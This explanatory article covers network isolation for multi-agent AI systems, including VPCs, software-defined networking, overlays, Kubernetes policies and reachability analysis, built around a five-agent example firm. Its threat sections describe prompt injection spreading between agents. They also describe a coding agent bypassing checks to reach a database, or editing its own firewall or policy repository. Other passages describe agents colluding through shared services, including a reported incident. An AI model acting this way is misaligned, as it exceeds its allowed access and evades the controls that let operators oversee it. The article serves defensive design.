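# Network isolation for AI agents: virtual private clouds, software-defined networking and overlay networks

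## Agents, networks and the ways of separating them

Network isolation restricts which computers or programs on a network can exchange traffic, so that a fault or an intruder in one cannot reach all the others. Operators of large data centres built much of today's isolation technology to keep their customers' traffic separate. The same technology is now also used to control which AI agents may message each other and what else each agent may reach. A segment is a part of a network with rules that restrict traffic between it and the other parts.

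### Agents, and why systems run several

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. For network isolation, the tools matter more than the model because tools such as a browser, a database connection or a mail account let it reach other machines. Without tools, a model only produces text.

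One agent could hold all of these tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), which proposes access rules, contrasts this design with multi-agent systems, in which each agent manages particular applications and tools. It notes that developers increasingly choose the multi-agent design for complex workflows. Its formal model gives each agent a language model, a set of tools and a memory, and represents a message as a triple (a₁, a₂, msg) of sender, receiver and text. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), companies already run agents that orchestrate one another in production. Dividing the work lets jobs run in parallel and means that no single agent needs every permission, though the latter advantage disappears if each agent can ask any other to act for it.

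The example used throughout is an invented firm that runs five agents. The planner takes requests from staff and divides them into jobs. The web reader opens web pages, the coder writes and runs programs, the records agent queries the customer database, and the mail agent reads and sends mail. A typical request might be to compare the firm's renewals with its competitors' published prices and mail the result to the sales team.

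### One message from the planner to the coder

Suppose that each agent has its own virtual machine, a computer emulated in software. Many virtual machines can share one physical server, called the host. Every machine on the network has an address, such as 10.0.1.10 for the planner's and 10.0.2.20 for the coder's. When the planner has a job for the coder, its program holds only a name, such as "coder.internal", so the planner's machine first looks up the address on a name server, part of the Domain Name System (DNS). The planner has therefore exchanged traffic with a third machine before the coder receives anything. The other four agents use the same name server, which makes it a shared service, a system that several segments may all use.

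The planner's machine then cuts the message into packets. Each packet's header contains the address it came from, the address it is going to, and a port, which is a number that identifies one program on the receiving machine. The coder's machine might accept jobs on port 8443 and remote logins on port 22.

Addresses come in blocks called subnets. In the usual notation, 10.0.1.0/24 means that the first 24 of an address's 32 bits are fixed, which leaves 256 addresses. The coder's address lies outside that block, so the planner's machine passes the packet to a router, physical or virtual. The router's table gives the next stop for each range of addresses, and the router drops any packet that has no matching route. Inside a cloud network, however, agents are seldom separated by missing routes. Google Cloud's *VPC networks*, for example, describes routes that the system generates between all the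 subnets of a network.

A firewall compares each packet's addresses, protocol and port with a list of rules and lets it through or drops it. Under a default-deny policy, it blocks any connection that no rule permits. Google Cloud applies default deny to traffic arriving at a machine but not to egress, the traffic that leaves it. However, unless an organisation turns the feature off, each new project starts with a ready-made network whose rules permit traffic between all its machines, so agents placed there can reach one another by default. Agents in a custom network cannot do so until someone writes rules that allow it, but each can still open connections to the internet if it has a route and a usable address. Of these two defaults, open egress is probably the worse one for agents, because it lets data out.

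A firewall that tracks connections lets the coder's answer return on the connection the planner opened, so one rule allowing the planner to connect to the coder lets text pass in both directions. The firewall does not examine what the text means, so it treats a harmless job and a hostile instruction the same way if they have the same header.

### Virtual private clouds, software-defined networking and overlays

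A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a customer's isolated virtual network on a cloud provider's shared hardware. Amazon Web Services' *How Amazon VPC works* describes it as logically isolated from the other virtual networks in the same cloud. The customer picks the address range, divides it into subnets, adds gateways to the outside and attaches rules to the machines. The provider separates the VPC from other networks, but separation inside it depends on how the customer configures it. Customers can also loosen the outer isolation by using the provider's tools to connect one VPC to another.

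Software-defined networking (SDN) means running a network from a program that sets the forwarding rules of its switches or hosts. The control plane decides the rules, and the data plane applies them to each packet. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) explains that in traditional routers and switches the control plane was usually tightly coupled with the device, so the network's decisions were spread across its devices. SDN separates the two planes and lets software program the devices through an interface, though the same document describes "increasing confusion" about what exactly counts as SDN. SDN matters for agents because a central program can hold one list of permitted connections.

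An overlay network is a virtual network whose packets travel inside the packets of another network, the underlay. *Problem Statement* (Narten, Gray and colleagues, 2014), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, describes this process in three steps. When the planner sends a packet to the coder, a switch at the edge, often software on the planner's host, first looks up which host holds the coder's machine. It then wraps the packet in an outer packet addressed to that host, with an added header that identifies the virtual network. Finally, the underlay forwards the outer packet using only the outer address, and the edge switch at the far end unwraps and delivers the original. The underlay needs no information about customers and may even use a different protocol from the overlay, according to *Framework for DC Network Virtualization* (Lasserre, 2014). Two customers can both use the address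 10.0.2.20 without a collision, and a packet can pass from one virtual network to another only through a gateway connected to both.

A VPC is usually an overlay run by an SDN controller, so the three ideas are not alternatives. *Andromeda* (Dalton, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) describes the system beneath Google's VPCs. Its controllers record where every virtual machine runs, along with the firewall rules and routes, and install the relevant part of this information in each host's software switch. Hosts send packets for which they have no forwarding rule to dedicated gateways, which hold forwarding information for all the virtual networks. Microsoft's *Virtual networks for software-defined datacenters* describes a similar system, in which the controller rewrites the switches' tables when a machine moves to another host.

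An identifier in a header, along with the software that writes and checks it, therefore keeps two customers or two agents apart without separate cables or boxes. Narten and colleagues point out that the underlay contributes less to isolation here than in older designs whose switches use the identifier for forwarding. They say the main danger on the control side is that an unauthorised party could compromise the protocol that sets the rules.

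### Twenty paths, of which the work needs eight

On an unrestricted network, each of the five agents can send to the four others, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 directed paths. Direction matters because the planner sends jobs to the web reader, while the text that comes back may contain whatever a stranger has put on a web page. The firm's work needs eight of these paths, four from the planner to the workers and four for their answers. The other twelve run between workers, and the table gives a plausible harm for each.

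| From | To web reader | To coder | To records agent | To mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | – | A page's instructions run as code | A page's instructions query customer data | A page's instructions go out as the firm's mail |
| Coder | Program output leaves in web requests | – | A faulty program alters records | A faulty program sends mail in bulk |
| Records agent | Customer data leaves in web requests | Customer data ends up in code and logs | – | Customer data leaves by mail |
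| Mail agent | A stranger's mail picks the pages to open | A stranger's mail runs as code | A stranger's mail queries customer data | – |

Some of these are worse than others. The coder might well need the web reader to fetch some documentation, and without a direct path it has to go through the planner, which is slower and adds to the planner's load. For most of the table, though, the firm gives up nothing it wanted.

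The gap between possible and necessary paths widens as agents are added. There are n(n − 1) directed paths among n agents, but a planner with n − 1 workers needs only 2(n − 1). For a hundred agents, that is 9,900 paths against 198. A network in which everything may connect to everything is called flat. AWS lists flat networks among the common mistakes in *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* because they give every affected agent a direct path to every other.

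The count leaves out the agents' connections to the outside world. The web reader needs the web, the mail agent needs a mail server, and the coder may need a repository of software packages. The count also leaves out transitive paths, which are routes through a third party. Because the eight permitted paths connect, text can still go from the web reader through the planner to the mail agent, even after the twelve direct paths are deleted.

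### Three ways for separation to matter

The threat that security writers discuss most is prompt injection, text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. When the web reader opens a page containing such text, it starts working for the page's author. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), cites 2024 work by Lee and Tiwari in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others through their ordinary messages. Such movement from one compromised machine or agent to others in the same organisation is called lateral movement. Network rules don't prevent the injection, but they determine whether the compromised web reader can contact the records agent directly or only the planner. Jing and colleagues conclude from the literature, not from their own measurements, that boundaries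 work better when the system's structure enforces them than when a prompt asks the model to respect them.

An agent can do damage without an attacker. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST CAISI Issues Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST's request for comments on agent security also covers models that behave harmfully without malicious input, through misaligned goals or specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). In the example, the coder has to speed up a slow report, finds the database's address in a configuration file and connects to it directly, bypassing the records agent and its checks. Default deny would block this connection even if nobody had foreseen the mistake, because an allowlist names the destinations a workload may reach, and the database is not on the coder's. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic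 AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix says he restricts his agents this way, allowing them to communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target".

Agents that cooperate without permission pose a harder problem. A mail agent may refuse an order from a captured web reader, but operators cannot count on a refusal when both agents are taking part in an unauthorised exchange, and both can try any channel that exists. Rules about direct connections are then only a partial defence, since two agents with no path between them may both be able to write to the same file store or package repository. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be separate exchanged messages through a service they shared.

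### What network rules leave to other controls

Network isolation controls only the traffic between machines. Google Cloud, for example, enforces its firewall rules at each virtual machine, so it can control and log only traffic entering or leaving that machine. If the firm runs the coder and the records agent on the same virtual machine to save money, none of those rules applies between them.

Host isolation separates programs running on the same machine. An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own memory, open files and network ports, and a sandbox tightens those limits around untrusted code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that the agents it examined had no deliberate equivalent of this separation internally, and that the tools an agent called one after another all shared the same model context. A web page and a customer record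 can therefore end up in the same context, where neither a firewall nor a sandbox separates them. In practice, host and network isolation overlap. Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner told IT Brew that an organisation can build a sandbox from network segmentation and firewall rules, without a dedicated product.

Identity controls establish who is calling and what that caller may request. A network rule that admits traffic from the planner's address admits anything sent from that address, including traffic from another program on the same machine. AWS states that segmentation alone does not verify a caller's identity, and warns of agents that impersonate a coordinator. It recommends that the receiving side check credentials before acting on a request. Credential checks do not catch a planner that has taken in an injected instruction, or two agents that cooperate without permission, because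 these agents still present valid credentials. A firm that wants all three protections has to set up each one, and a claim that its agents are "isolated" is unclear unless it specifies which kind of isolation is meant.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how well networks keep agents apart is very mixed in kind. Design research describes a mechanism and usually measures a prototype, which shows that the mechanism can work when its designers run it. A formal proof goes further because it covers every case in its model, but it does not cover parts of the real network that the model omits, such as a forgotten name server. Cloud providers' documents and protocol specifications describe what a system is supposed to do, but they cannot establish that a given installation does it. For the providers' closed systems, there is often little other evidence.

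Laboratory experiments on groups of agents can vary one thing at a time, such as who may message whom, and count how often an error or an attack spreads. Their results apply only to the models and tasks tested, and models change quickly. An outside test can prove that a boundary had a hole, but not that it had none, because the testers may have missed one in the time they had. Incident reports are the most direct evidence, because they concern real agents on real networks. However, they are few, the company involved has often written or commissioned them, and they leave out the cases where the separation held, because nobody had a reason to record them.

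## Software-defined networking: one central policy for who may talk to whom

The firm in the running example could block its twelve unneeded paths by writing firewall rules on each machine. *SANE* (2006), a design for company networks by Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues, describes how that approach fails over time. The policy ends up spread over many devices, in rules that refer to addresses and physical ports, and the rules often break when a machine moves. A single firewall at the entrance is simpler, but an intruder who gets past it can reach everything inside. The main concern for agents is that whoever controls a machine can switch off the firewall running on it. A coding agent with administrator rights on its own virtual machine can edit the firewall there, whether it is following instructions on a web page or only trying to get a blocked download to work.

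SANE puts one server, the Domain Controller, in charge of all connections. At first a machine can reach only the controller. It logs in, looks up the service it needs in the controller's directory and, if the service's access list permits it, receives a capability, which in networking means a token that entitles its holder to send. A SANE capability is an encrypted route. The controller encrypts the list of switches in layers, and each switch can decrypt only its own layer, which gives the next hop. Switches drop packets that lack a valid capability, and capabilities expire after a few minutes. A compromised machine cannot scan the network for targets because it has no route to them. To deploy SANE, a company had to replace its switches and either change its machines or put a translating proxy in front of each. Casado and colleagues ran their prototype for a month with seven workstations.

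### The first packet of a connection

A year later, *Ethane* (Casado, Freedman and colleagues, 2007) kept the central controller but dropped the encrypted routes, so that ordinary machines could join without changes and a company could replace its switches one at a time. The networking conference SIGCOMM gave Casado and colleagues a retrospective award in 2017 and credited Ethane in the citation with having "ushered in the age of Software-Defined Networking".

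An Ethane switch contains little more than a flow table and a secure channel to the controller. Each table entry has a set of header values to match and an action, such as forwarding the packet through a certain port or dropping it. Only the controller can add entries. The planner's machine has to register before it can send anything. The controller then gives the machine an address and records which switch port it uses, so that the controller can identify a packet's sender without relying on the packet's header alone.

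1. The planner's machine sends a packet to port 8443 on the coder's machine. The first switch compares the header with its flow table, finds no match and passes the packet to the controller, along with the number of the switch port on which it arrived.
2. The controller translates the switch port and the addresses into registered names, here "planner" and "coder", and checks the policy. It can allow the connection, deny it, or allow it only through a waypoint such as a filtering proxy.
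3. If the policy allows the connection, the controller computes a route and adds an entry for it to the flow table of every switch on the way.
4. The controller returns the packet to the first switch, which forwards it under the new entry. Later packets of the same connection match that entry and never go to the controller.
5. The entry disappears when the connection falls idle or the controller revokes it.

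Only the first packet of a connection waits for a decision. On a desktop PC of the time, the controller set up connections in under 1.5 milliseconds at loads of up to 11,000 new ones per second. Casado and colleagues ran Ethane for four months on a Stanford network of about 300 machines, which produced 30 to 40 new connections per second, with a peak of 750. They estimate from traffic records of larger networks that one controller could manage more than 20,000 machines, but they did not run it at that size. *Rethinking enterprise network control*, a later version of the paper, adds a second working network and a version of Ethane for widely sold switching chips. Agents probably don't change these results much, since a language model usually takes far longer than a millisecond to write a message.

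The controller also keeps a log that lets an operator work out later which machines tried to communicate. With agents, the refused attempts may be the most useful entries. A web reader normally has no reason to connect to the records agent, so an attempt could be the first visible sign of an injected instruction.

### One sentence of policy, compiled

Suppose the firm decides that the planner may send jobs to the coder and that nothing else may connect to the coder. In Pol-Eth, the policy language that Casado and colleagues wrote for Ethane, this takes two rules:

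```
[(hsrc="planner")∧(hdst="coder")∧(protocol="jobs")] : allow;
[(hdst="coder")] : deny;
```

Here "hsrc" is the source host, "hdst" is the destination host, and "jobs" is a name that the firm has registered for traffic to port 8443. If two rules conflict, the earlier one wins, so swapping these lines would cut the coder off completely. The controller then has to replace the names with values that a switch can compare with a header:

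| Order | From | To | Protocol and port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0.1.10, arriving on the planner's switch port | 10.0.2.20 | TCP, to port 8443 | Forward towards the coder |
| 2 | 10.0.2.20 | 10.0.1.10 | TCP, from port 8443, on a connection the planner opened | Forward towards the planner |
| 3 | Any | 10.0.2.20 | Any | Drop |

The second row allows answers, which the firm's sentence did not mention. Without this row, the coder could receive jobs but never report on them. The table shows what a switch would hold if the controller installed general rules in advance. Ethane mostly uses narrower entries, each covering a single connection and requiring every field to match exactly.

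If the coder's machine moves to another host, the two policy lines stay as they are and only the compiled values change. The names also make it cheap to cover the whole firm:

```
workers = ["web_reader","coder","records","mail"];
%%
[(hsrc="planner")∧(hdst=in("workers"))∧(protocol="jobs")] : allow;
[] : deny;
```

These rules permit the eight paths that the work needs and block the other twelve. Answers need no rules of their own because they travel on connections that the planner opened. To cover a hundred agents, the firm would only have to lengthen the list of workers. The last line, the most important in the file, has an empty condition, which matches everything. Casado and colleagues describe Ethane as a network that allows no communication without explicit permission. Yet the sample policy in their paper, adapted from the one they used at Stanford, ends with the opposite line, `[]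 : allow`, which lets through any connection that the other rules don't cover. A central controller makes default deny easy to write, but the operator still has to include it in the policy.

Default deny also blocks traffic the firm needs. Under the policy above, the planner cannot look up "coder.internal" on a separate name server, and the coder cannot download a software package. Each of these needs another rule, and each rule that admits several agents to the same server creates a shared service. Even SANE has one, because its machines publish the names of their services in the controller's directory. Two agents that could both read and write there could leave each other text. The firm would have to prevent this with SANE's access lists, which set who may view and who may publish in each directory.

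Casado and colleagues acknowledge that Ethane cannot prevent some kinds of communication. A permitted machine can still relay messages between machines that may not talk directly, and they expect that stopping this would require changes to the operating system. Such relaying is misuse among office computers, but it is the planner's job in the five-agent firm. Programs that cooperate can also disguise their traffic by agreeing to use a port that the policy reserves for something else. And if several users share a machine and the network cannot tell them apart, Ethane applies the loosest of their policies to all of them. If the records agent and the coder shared a virtual machine, the coder would therefore get the records agent's permissions.

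### Permission from the receiver or from the centre

Ethane is designed for a single organisation's network. *Off by Default!* (Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues, 2005) had already proposed blocking traffic by default across the whole Internet, which has no central administrator. In this scheme, a router forwards a packet to a machine only if that machine has declared that it accepts such traffic. A declaration gives an address, protocol and port, and can also list the permitted senders. A machine that declares nothing still receives replies to its own requests.

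Storing an exact list for every machine would overwhelm the routers, so the routers compress the declarations into Bloom filters, compact summaries that never miss a listed item but occasionally match an unlisted one. As a result, some unwanted packets travel most of the way before a router drops them. Ballani and colleagues accept this because they aim to reduce attacks across the Internet and describe enforcement as best-effort. A network meant to keep two agents apart would need an exact list at least at the last hop.

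*SIFF* (Yaar, Perrig and Song, 2004) uses capabilities to let a receiver stop a sender. The sender's first packet collects a short mark from each router on its way. A willing receiver returns these marks, and the sender includes them in later packets as its capability. Each router recomputes its own mark and drops a packet whose mark differs, so it doesn't have to keep a record of individual connections. The marks change over time, and a receiver can end the exchange by withholding the updates. Packets without a capability still get through at lower priority, because Yaar and colleagues wanted to protect servers from floods of traffic, not to isolate hosts from one another.

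*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a stricter design from 2005, the traffic validation architecture (TVA). Under TVA, senders must first get the receiver's permission, and network devices discard traffic without it.

All three proposals let the receiver decide, which makes sense if the receiver is the likely victim. A records agent would be safer, for example, if it declined all traffic from the web reader. But two agents that cooperate without authorisation will both consent, so receiver permission restrains neither. In SANE, the controller issues the capabilities, and the machines' consent can't replace them. Of these designs, only those with central control can restrain cooperating agents, unless an operator takes over the machines' declarations. Ballani and colleagues allow for this, since they expect some mix of administrator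 policy and user choice to determine what each machine accepts.

### Kubernetes policies and service meshes

A firm can already set central rules through the software that runs its programs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, puts programs in pods, each with its own network address. If each of the five agents has its own pod, all five can connect to one another until someone writes a network policy that restricts them.

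A network policy selects pods by their labels, such as "role: coder", and lists the connections it permits. A pod accepts all incoming connections until a policy covers its incoming traffic, after which it accepts only those that a policy permits. The same rule applies separately to outgoing traffic. The planner can therefore reach the coder only if the planner's outgoing rules and the coder's incoming rules both permit the connection.

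Standard Kubernetes network policies can only add permissions, not deny connections, and a connection goes through if any one policy allows it. Their order therefore doesn't matter, unlike in Pol-Eth, but a forgotten permissive policy stays in effect however many strict ones the firm adds later. Kubernetes stores the policies but relies on a separate network plugin to enforce them. If the installed plugin doesn't support them, they have no effect, and someone who reads only the policy files can think the network is separated when it isn't. The quickest check is to attempt a forbidden connection.

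Labels also create a risk when agents manage infrastructure. If the coder is allowed to create pods and choose their labels, it can choose which rules apply to them. For example, it could give a pod the planner's access by labeling it "role: planner".

A service mesh replaces labels and addresses with identities that the other side can check. It usually places a sidecar, a small enforcing proxy, beside each program and issues the program a certificate. When the planner calls the coder, their sidecars verify each other's certificates, encrypt the connection and apply rules based on these identities. Sidecars handle whole requests as well as packets, so a rule can let the planner submit a job to the coder but not open the coder's settings page. A program that bypasses its sidecar also bypasses the sidecar's rules, so a network policy underneath is still useful for limiting which pods the program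 can reach.

### An enforcer outside the agent

Tran and colleagues at the University of Chicago extend this pattern from ordinary programs to agents. They argue that most current defences depend on the agent itself. Developers write security instructions into the prompt or train the model to follow them. But a language model does not behave the same way every time, and after a prompt injection the agent would have to restrain itself. The argument is convincing for prompts and training. It applies less well to sandboxes and separate filters, which the paper also counts as agent-level defences but which work without the agent's cooperation.

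A firewall can keep the records agent from contacting an unapproved address, but not from sending too much information to an approved one. So besides moving the check into the network, Tran and colleagues propose judging each flow of information by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the roles of the sender and recipient, whom the information concerns, its type, and the terms on which it is shared. Medical details may be appropriate to send to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service, even if the agent may contact both. Tran and colleagues want to turn such norms into a function that a checkpoint can run at every hop, with the sender, recipient, task and data labels as its inputs.

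The architecture has two main parts. A control plane, inside the company and out of the agents' reach, stores and distributes the policies. Unlike Ethane's controller, it takes no part in individual decisions. A sidecar beside each agent makes those decisions, intercepting every external action, including tool calls, file access, memory operations and messages to other agents.

Inside the sidecar, a classifier sorts the requests by type of action, sensitivity and risk. It sends clear cases to a deterministic engine, which applies access lists, tool permissions and rate limits. If the decision depends on a request's purpose, the request goes to a second engine, which gathers context such as the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions before deciding. This second check is slower and less certain, so the sidecar uses it only for requests that need it.

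The sidecar can handle a request in four ways. In the five-agent firm, it would *allow* the planner to send the coder an ordinary job. If the records agent included the customers' dates of birth in an answer about renewals, the sidecar could *redact* the dates and pass on the rest. It would *deny* a connection from the web reader to the records agent. If the mail agent were about to send the finished comparison to an address outside the sales team, the sidecar could hold the message and *ask the user*. Asking helps only if it is rare, since people who face many such questions may start approving them without reading them.

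Tran and colleagues also borrow the closed default and the capability. For each task, an agent would receive a small set of revocable capabilities that name the permitted destination, the type of data and the purpose. A trusted authority would issue them, so neither the agent nor the one it wants to contact could grant the access. They see how fine-grained these capabilities should be as an open research question.

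The paper acknowledges some limitations. The second engine relies partly on context that the agent supplies, so an attacker who manipulates that context can get a forbidden action approved. The sidecar also cannot monitor or restrict what happens to a message once it reaches a service outside the company. So far, the checks cover only what an agent sends, so the pages that the web reader receives are unfiltered. Tran and colleagues expect incoming traffic to be much harder to check, because a malicious sender can hide or falsify the necessary information.

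Agents that create other agents cause a different problem. Fixed rules work if the firm knows all its agents in advance, but a planner may start a sub-agent halfway through a task, before any rule for it exists. The sub-agent can then do nothing under default deny, or too much if it inherits the planner's permissions. In the paper, each agent declares its role and trust level at startup, and the control plane derives its capabilities from that declaration. This fits poorly with the principle that agents should not claim their own capabilities, unless someone other than the agent vouches for the declaration.

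The design has another limitation that the paper does not list. Tran and colleagues criticise earlier privacy defences for relying on a model's judgement, which makes enforcement probabilistic. Yet their own context-aware checks also use models, and the policies that the control plane distributes include a list of approved ones. A model outside the agent is harder to manipulate than the agent itself, since it need not read every web page the agent reads, but its enforcement is still probabilistic. Only the deterministic engine therefore provides firm guarantees, while the context-aware engine adds a useful but fallible filter.

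Tran and colleagues present a reference design and report no measurements. They do not test it against attacks, count wrongly blocked requests or time the delay a sidecar adds. Ethane had been in daily use for months when its paper appeared, so the evidence is much stronger for central control of connections than for central control of what agents send over them.

### The end-to-end objection

A network engineer might object to all of this by citing the end-to-end argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark published in 1984 and which favours putting functions at the endpoints rather than in the network. The Internet grew on that principle, with capable machines at the edges and a simple network between them. Yaar and colleagues point out the drawback that any machine can send packets to any other and the target cannot stop them before they arrive.

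Tran and colleagues reply that the argument is narrower than people usually assume. It assigns a function to the endpoints when only the endpoints can carry it out correctly and completely. Here the endpoint is the agent, and an agent open to manipulation cannot reliably block its own leaks. A control outside the agent observes every outbound flow and, they say, can carry out the whole function without help from another component.

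The first part of the reply holds up well, but the second is overstated. A network can completely enforce a rule about who may connect to whom if all traffic passes through it, but it cannot completely enforce a rule about the meaning of that traffic, as the paper acknowledges in its remarks on manipulated context. Some endpoints can also check requests better than the network can. The customer database, for example, is ordinary software that text on a web page cannot manipulate, and it can check which records a caller may read more precisely than a sidecar that sees only the request. The end-to-end argument therefore still supports keeping strict checks in the database and the mail server, but it gives no reason to trust the agent between them.

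### Central control for speed

*Software-Defined Agentic Serving* (Agarwal, Laju and colleagues, 2026) borrows from SDN to make groups of agents faster rather than more secure. In its example, a developer agent writes functions and a tester agent checks them. The developer can send all its functions in one batch, send them one by one, or stream the text as it writes. The fastest method depends on how busy the system is, but programmers usually choose one in advance. In the paper's design, a central controller collects load figures and switches between the three methods while the agents work.

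In the prototype, choosing the right method raised throughput by up to 3.6 times compared with a badly chosen fixed method. In a second test with two copies of the tester, balancing the load between them performed 2.3 times better than no balancing. These results are preliminary, come from very small systems, and do not cover isolation.

The design relies on the agents' cooperation, which matters for isolation. The controller changes an agent's settings by calling a standard function, and the agent's own software has to carry out the change. That is fine for batch sizes, since an agent gains nothing by ignoring them, but a captured agent could ignore an order to stop sending. The controller can also reroute requests and copy a model's stored working state from one instance to another, which moves information between machines, possibly including text from an earlier task. A firm that runs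 both a performance controller and a security controller should give the security controller priority, or requests may be sent over a faster route that the policy forbids.

### When the controller fails

A network that needs a central controller's permission for every new connection has a single point of failure. In Ethane's simplest arrangement, an idle spare controller holds a copy of the policy and takes over if the first one stops, but every machine then has to log in again. When Casado and colleagues repeatedly crashed the controller while fetching 275 files, the job took 43 seconds with four crashes, compared with 26 seconds without any. A spare that also keeps current records of connected machines recovers faster, and several active controllers can share the load. Capacity is less of a concern. SANE's controller could issue 40,000 capabilities per second for routes of ten switches,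 while traffic records from a laboratory with about 8,000 addresses implied a peak of fewer than 200 requests per second.

Designs that distribute their rules in advance, as Tran and colleagues propose and as Google's Andromeda largely does, handle a controller outage better because the sidecars or switches can keep applying the rules they have. But the controller cannot update those rules while it is down, so if the web reader is captured during the outage, the operator cannot withdraw its permissions centrally.

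A compromised controller is much worse than one that stops responding, because whoever holds it can open every path. Spare controllers increase this risk, since each is another machine with full authority. Casado and colleagues suggest splitting SANE's secret key among a few servers so that any two of them must cooperate to issue a capability. An intruder who captures one server then gains no additional access. Their prototype ran only one controller and did not split the key.

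For a firm with agents, the more likely way in may be the policy file. Many firms keep network rules in the same code repositories as their other software and automatically install whatever the repository contains. If the coding agent can change that repository without human review, it effectively has write access to the controller, even with no network path to it.

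## What can be proved about a separated network

A policy file lists permitted connections one at a time, but the firm is mainly concerned with what they allow in combination. Someone who reads the web reader's rules and then the coder's can easily miss a route that runs through both. Such routes can be counted if the network is drawn as a directed graph, in which each agent or service is a point and an arrow runs from one point to another if information may flow that way. *MESA* (2026), a method for choosing which channels between agents to protect first, uses this model, as does *MOC* (2026), a design for communication among agents. *MESA* also assumes that the attacker knows the whole graph, so a defence cannot depend on hiding it.

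### From direct to transitive reachability

One agent reaches another directly if a single arrow joins them, and transitively if a chain of arrows does. The usual way to record the direct arrows is a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if i may send to j. In the five-agent firm, only the planner (P) may talk to the web reader (W), coder (C), records agent (R) and mail agent (M):

```
      P  W  C  R  M
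P     0  1  1  1  1
W     1  0  0  0  0
C     1  0  0  0  0
R     1  0  0  0  0
M     1  0  0  0  0
```

The eight 1s are the open paths, out of a possible 20. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the number of two-step routes between each pair:

(A²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Aₖⱼ

For the web reader and the coder, the only nonzero term in this sum is the one where k is the planner, which is 1 × 1 = 1. The same holds for all 12 worker-to-worker pairs, so A + A² has a positive entry for each of the 20 pairs, and every agent can reach every other. Larger graphs may need A³ and higher powers, but a graph with n points needs no power above n − 1, because a shortest route never visits the same point twice.

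The multiplication assumes that every point passes on whatever it receives. That is true of a planner that pastes the web reader's text into the coder's next job, but it need not be true of every planner. Two rules make the assumption explicit:

```
reach(x, y) ← flow(x, y)
reach(x, y) ← reach(x, z) ∧ forwards(z) ∧ reach(z, y)
```

Under these rules, a direct arrow always counts, and a chain counts only if the point in the middle forwards. If the planner forwards nothing unchecked, no chain through it counts, so none of the 12 worker-to-worker pairs is connected and only the 8 direct paths remain. The firewall rules are the same whether the firm has 8 connected pairs or 20, and the number depends entirely on how the planner behaves.

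The planner still has to pass the price comparison to the mail agent, so a count of zero means only that no worker can get text of its own choosing past the check. That result is no more reliable than the check itself. A planner that accepts only a product code and a price from the web reader leaves much less room for an injected instruction than one that accepts free text.

Checking each message separately can also miss a leak. In *Judging Before Propagation*, Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026) point out that a harmless disclosure can become harmful when the recipient combines it with information it already has or passes it on. The records agent might send the planner a list of customer numbers for one job and a list of overdue debts by customer number for another. Wu and colleagues represent the planned workflow as a graph and judge each item by how far it is meant to travel and what each recipient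 has already learned. To make such a judgement, the planner would need a memory of past disclosures, which a packet filter does not have.

### Adding a shared repository

Suppose the planner forwards nothing unchecked, but the firm gives the web reader and the coder a package repository that both can read and write. The repository is designed to return what it stores, so it forwards data between them. Each can now reach the other, which reopens 2 of the 12 pairs. In general, k workers with full access reopen k(k − 1) pairs, so adding a third worker raises the count to 6, and adding the fourth reopens all 12.

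The count falls if some workers may only write and others may only read, because information then flows only from writers to readers.

| Workers' access to the repository | Connected worker pairs, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Two read and write | 2 |
| One only writes, another only reads | 1 |
| Two only write, the other two only read | 4 |
| One only writes, the other three only read | 3 |
| All four read and write | 12 |
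| All four only read | 0 |

The last row is probably the best arrangement for packages, as long as staff or a separate, trusted process does the writing. The web reader takes in text from strangers and the records agent handles customer data, so neither should be able to leave anything where other agents will find it. The coder may need to publish packages, in which case the count is 3.

A packet filter alone cannot enforce this distinction, because packets travel both ways on any connection it permits. The repository itself, or a proxy that parses requests to it, has to reject the writes.

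An agent that uses two shared services can also link them. If the coder and the records agent share a file store as well, and every worker has full access to the services it uses, the two services reopen four pairs. If the coder also copies text between the services, the web reader and the records agent can reach each other, bringing the total to six. An honest coder might never do this, but a captured or cooperating one might. Anyone worried about cooperating agents should therefore assume that every agent forwards what it receives. If that includes the planner, all 20 pairs are connected even without a repository.

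### Checking the rules automatically

Working out the arrows for five agents by hand takes a few minutes, but a large network may have hundreds of thousands of rules, and some of its devices rewrite addresses in transit. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) treats a packet header as a string of bits, ignoring what its fields mean. It writes a set of headers as a pattern of 0, 1 and x, where x stands for either value, and models each router or firewall as a function that turns the set of headers going in into the set coming out. To check whether one machine can reach another, the software starts with every header the first could send and passes that set through each device on each path. If no headers are left at the destination, no packet from the first machine can get there.

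An invented network with four-bit headers illustrates the method. The first two bits identify the sender, and the last two identify the receiver. The planner is 00, the web reader is 01 and the records agent is 10.

1. The web reader's machine could put anything in a header, so the starting set is xxxx.
2. The switch at its edge drops packets with a false sender number, which leaves 01xx.
3. The firewall in front of the records agent accepts only packets from the planner to the records agent, which is the pattern 0010.
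4. The patterns 01xx and 0010 disagree in the second bit, so they have no header in common. The web reader cannot reach the records agent directly.

Without the check in step 2, intersecting the starting set xxxx with the firewall's pattern would leave 0010. The web reader could then get through the firewall by using the planner's number, even though the rule looks correct.

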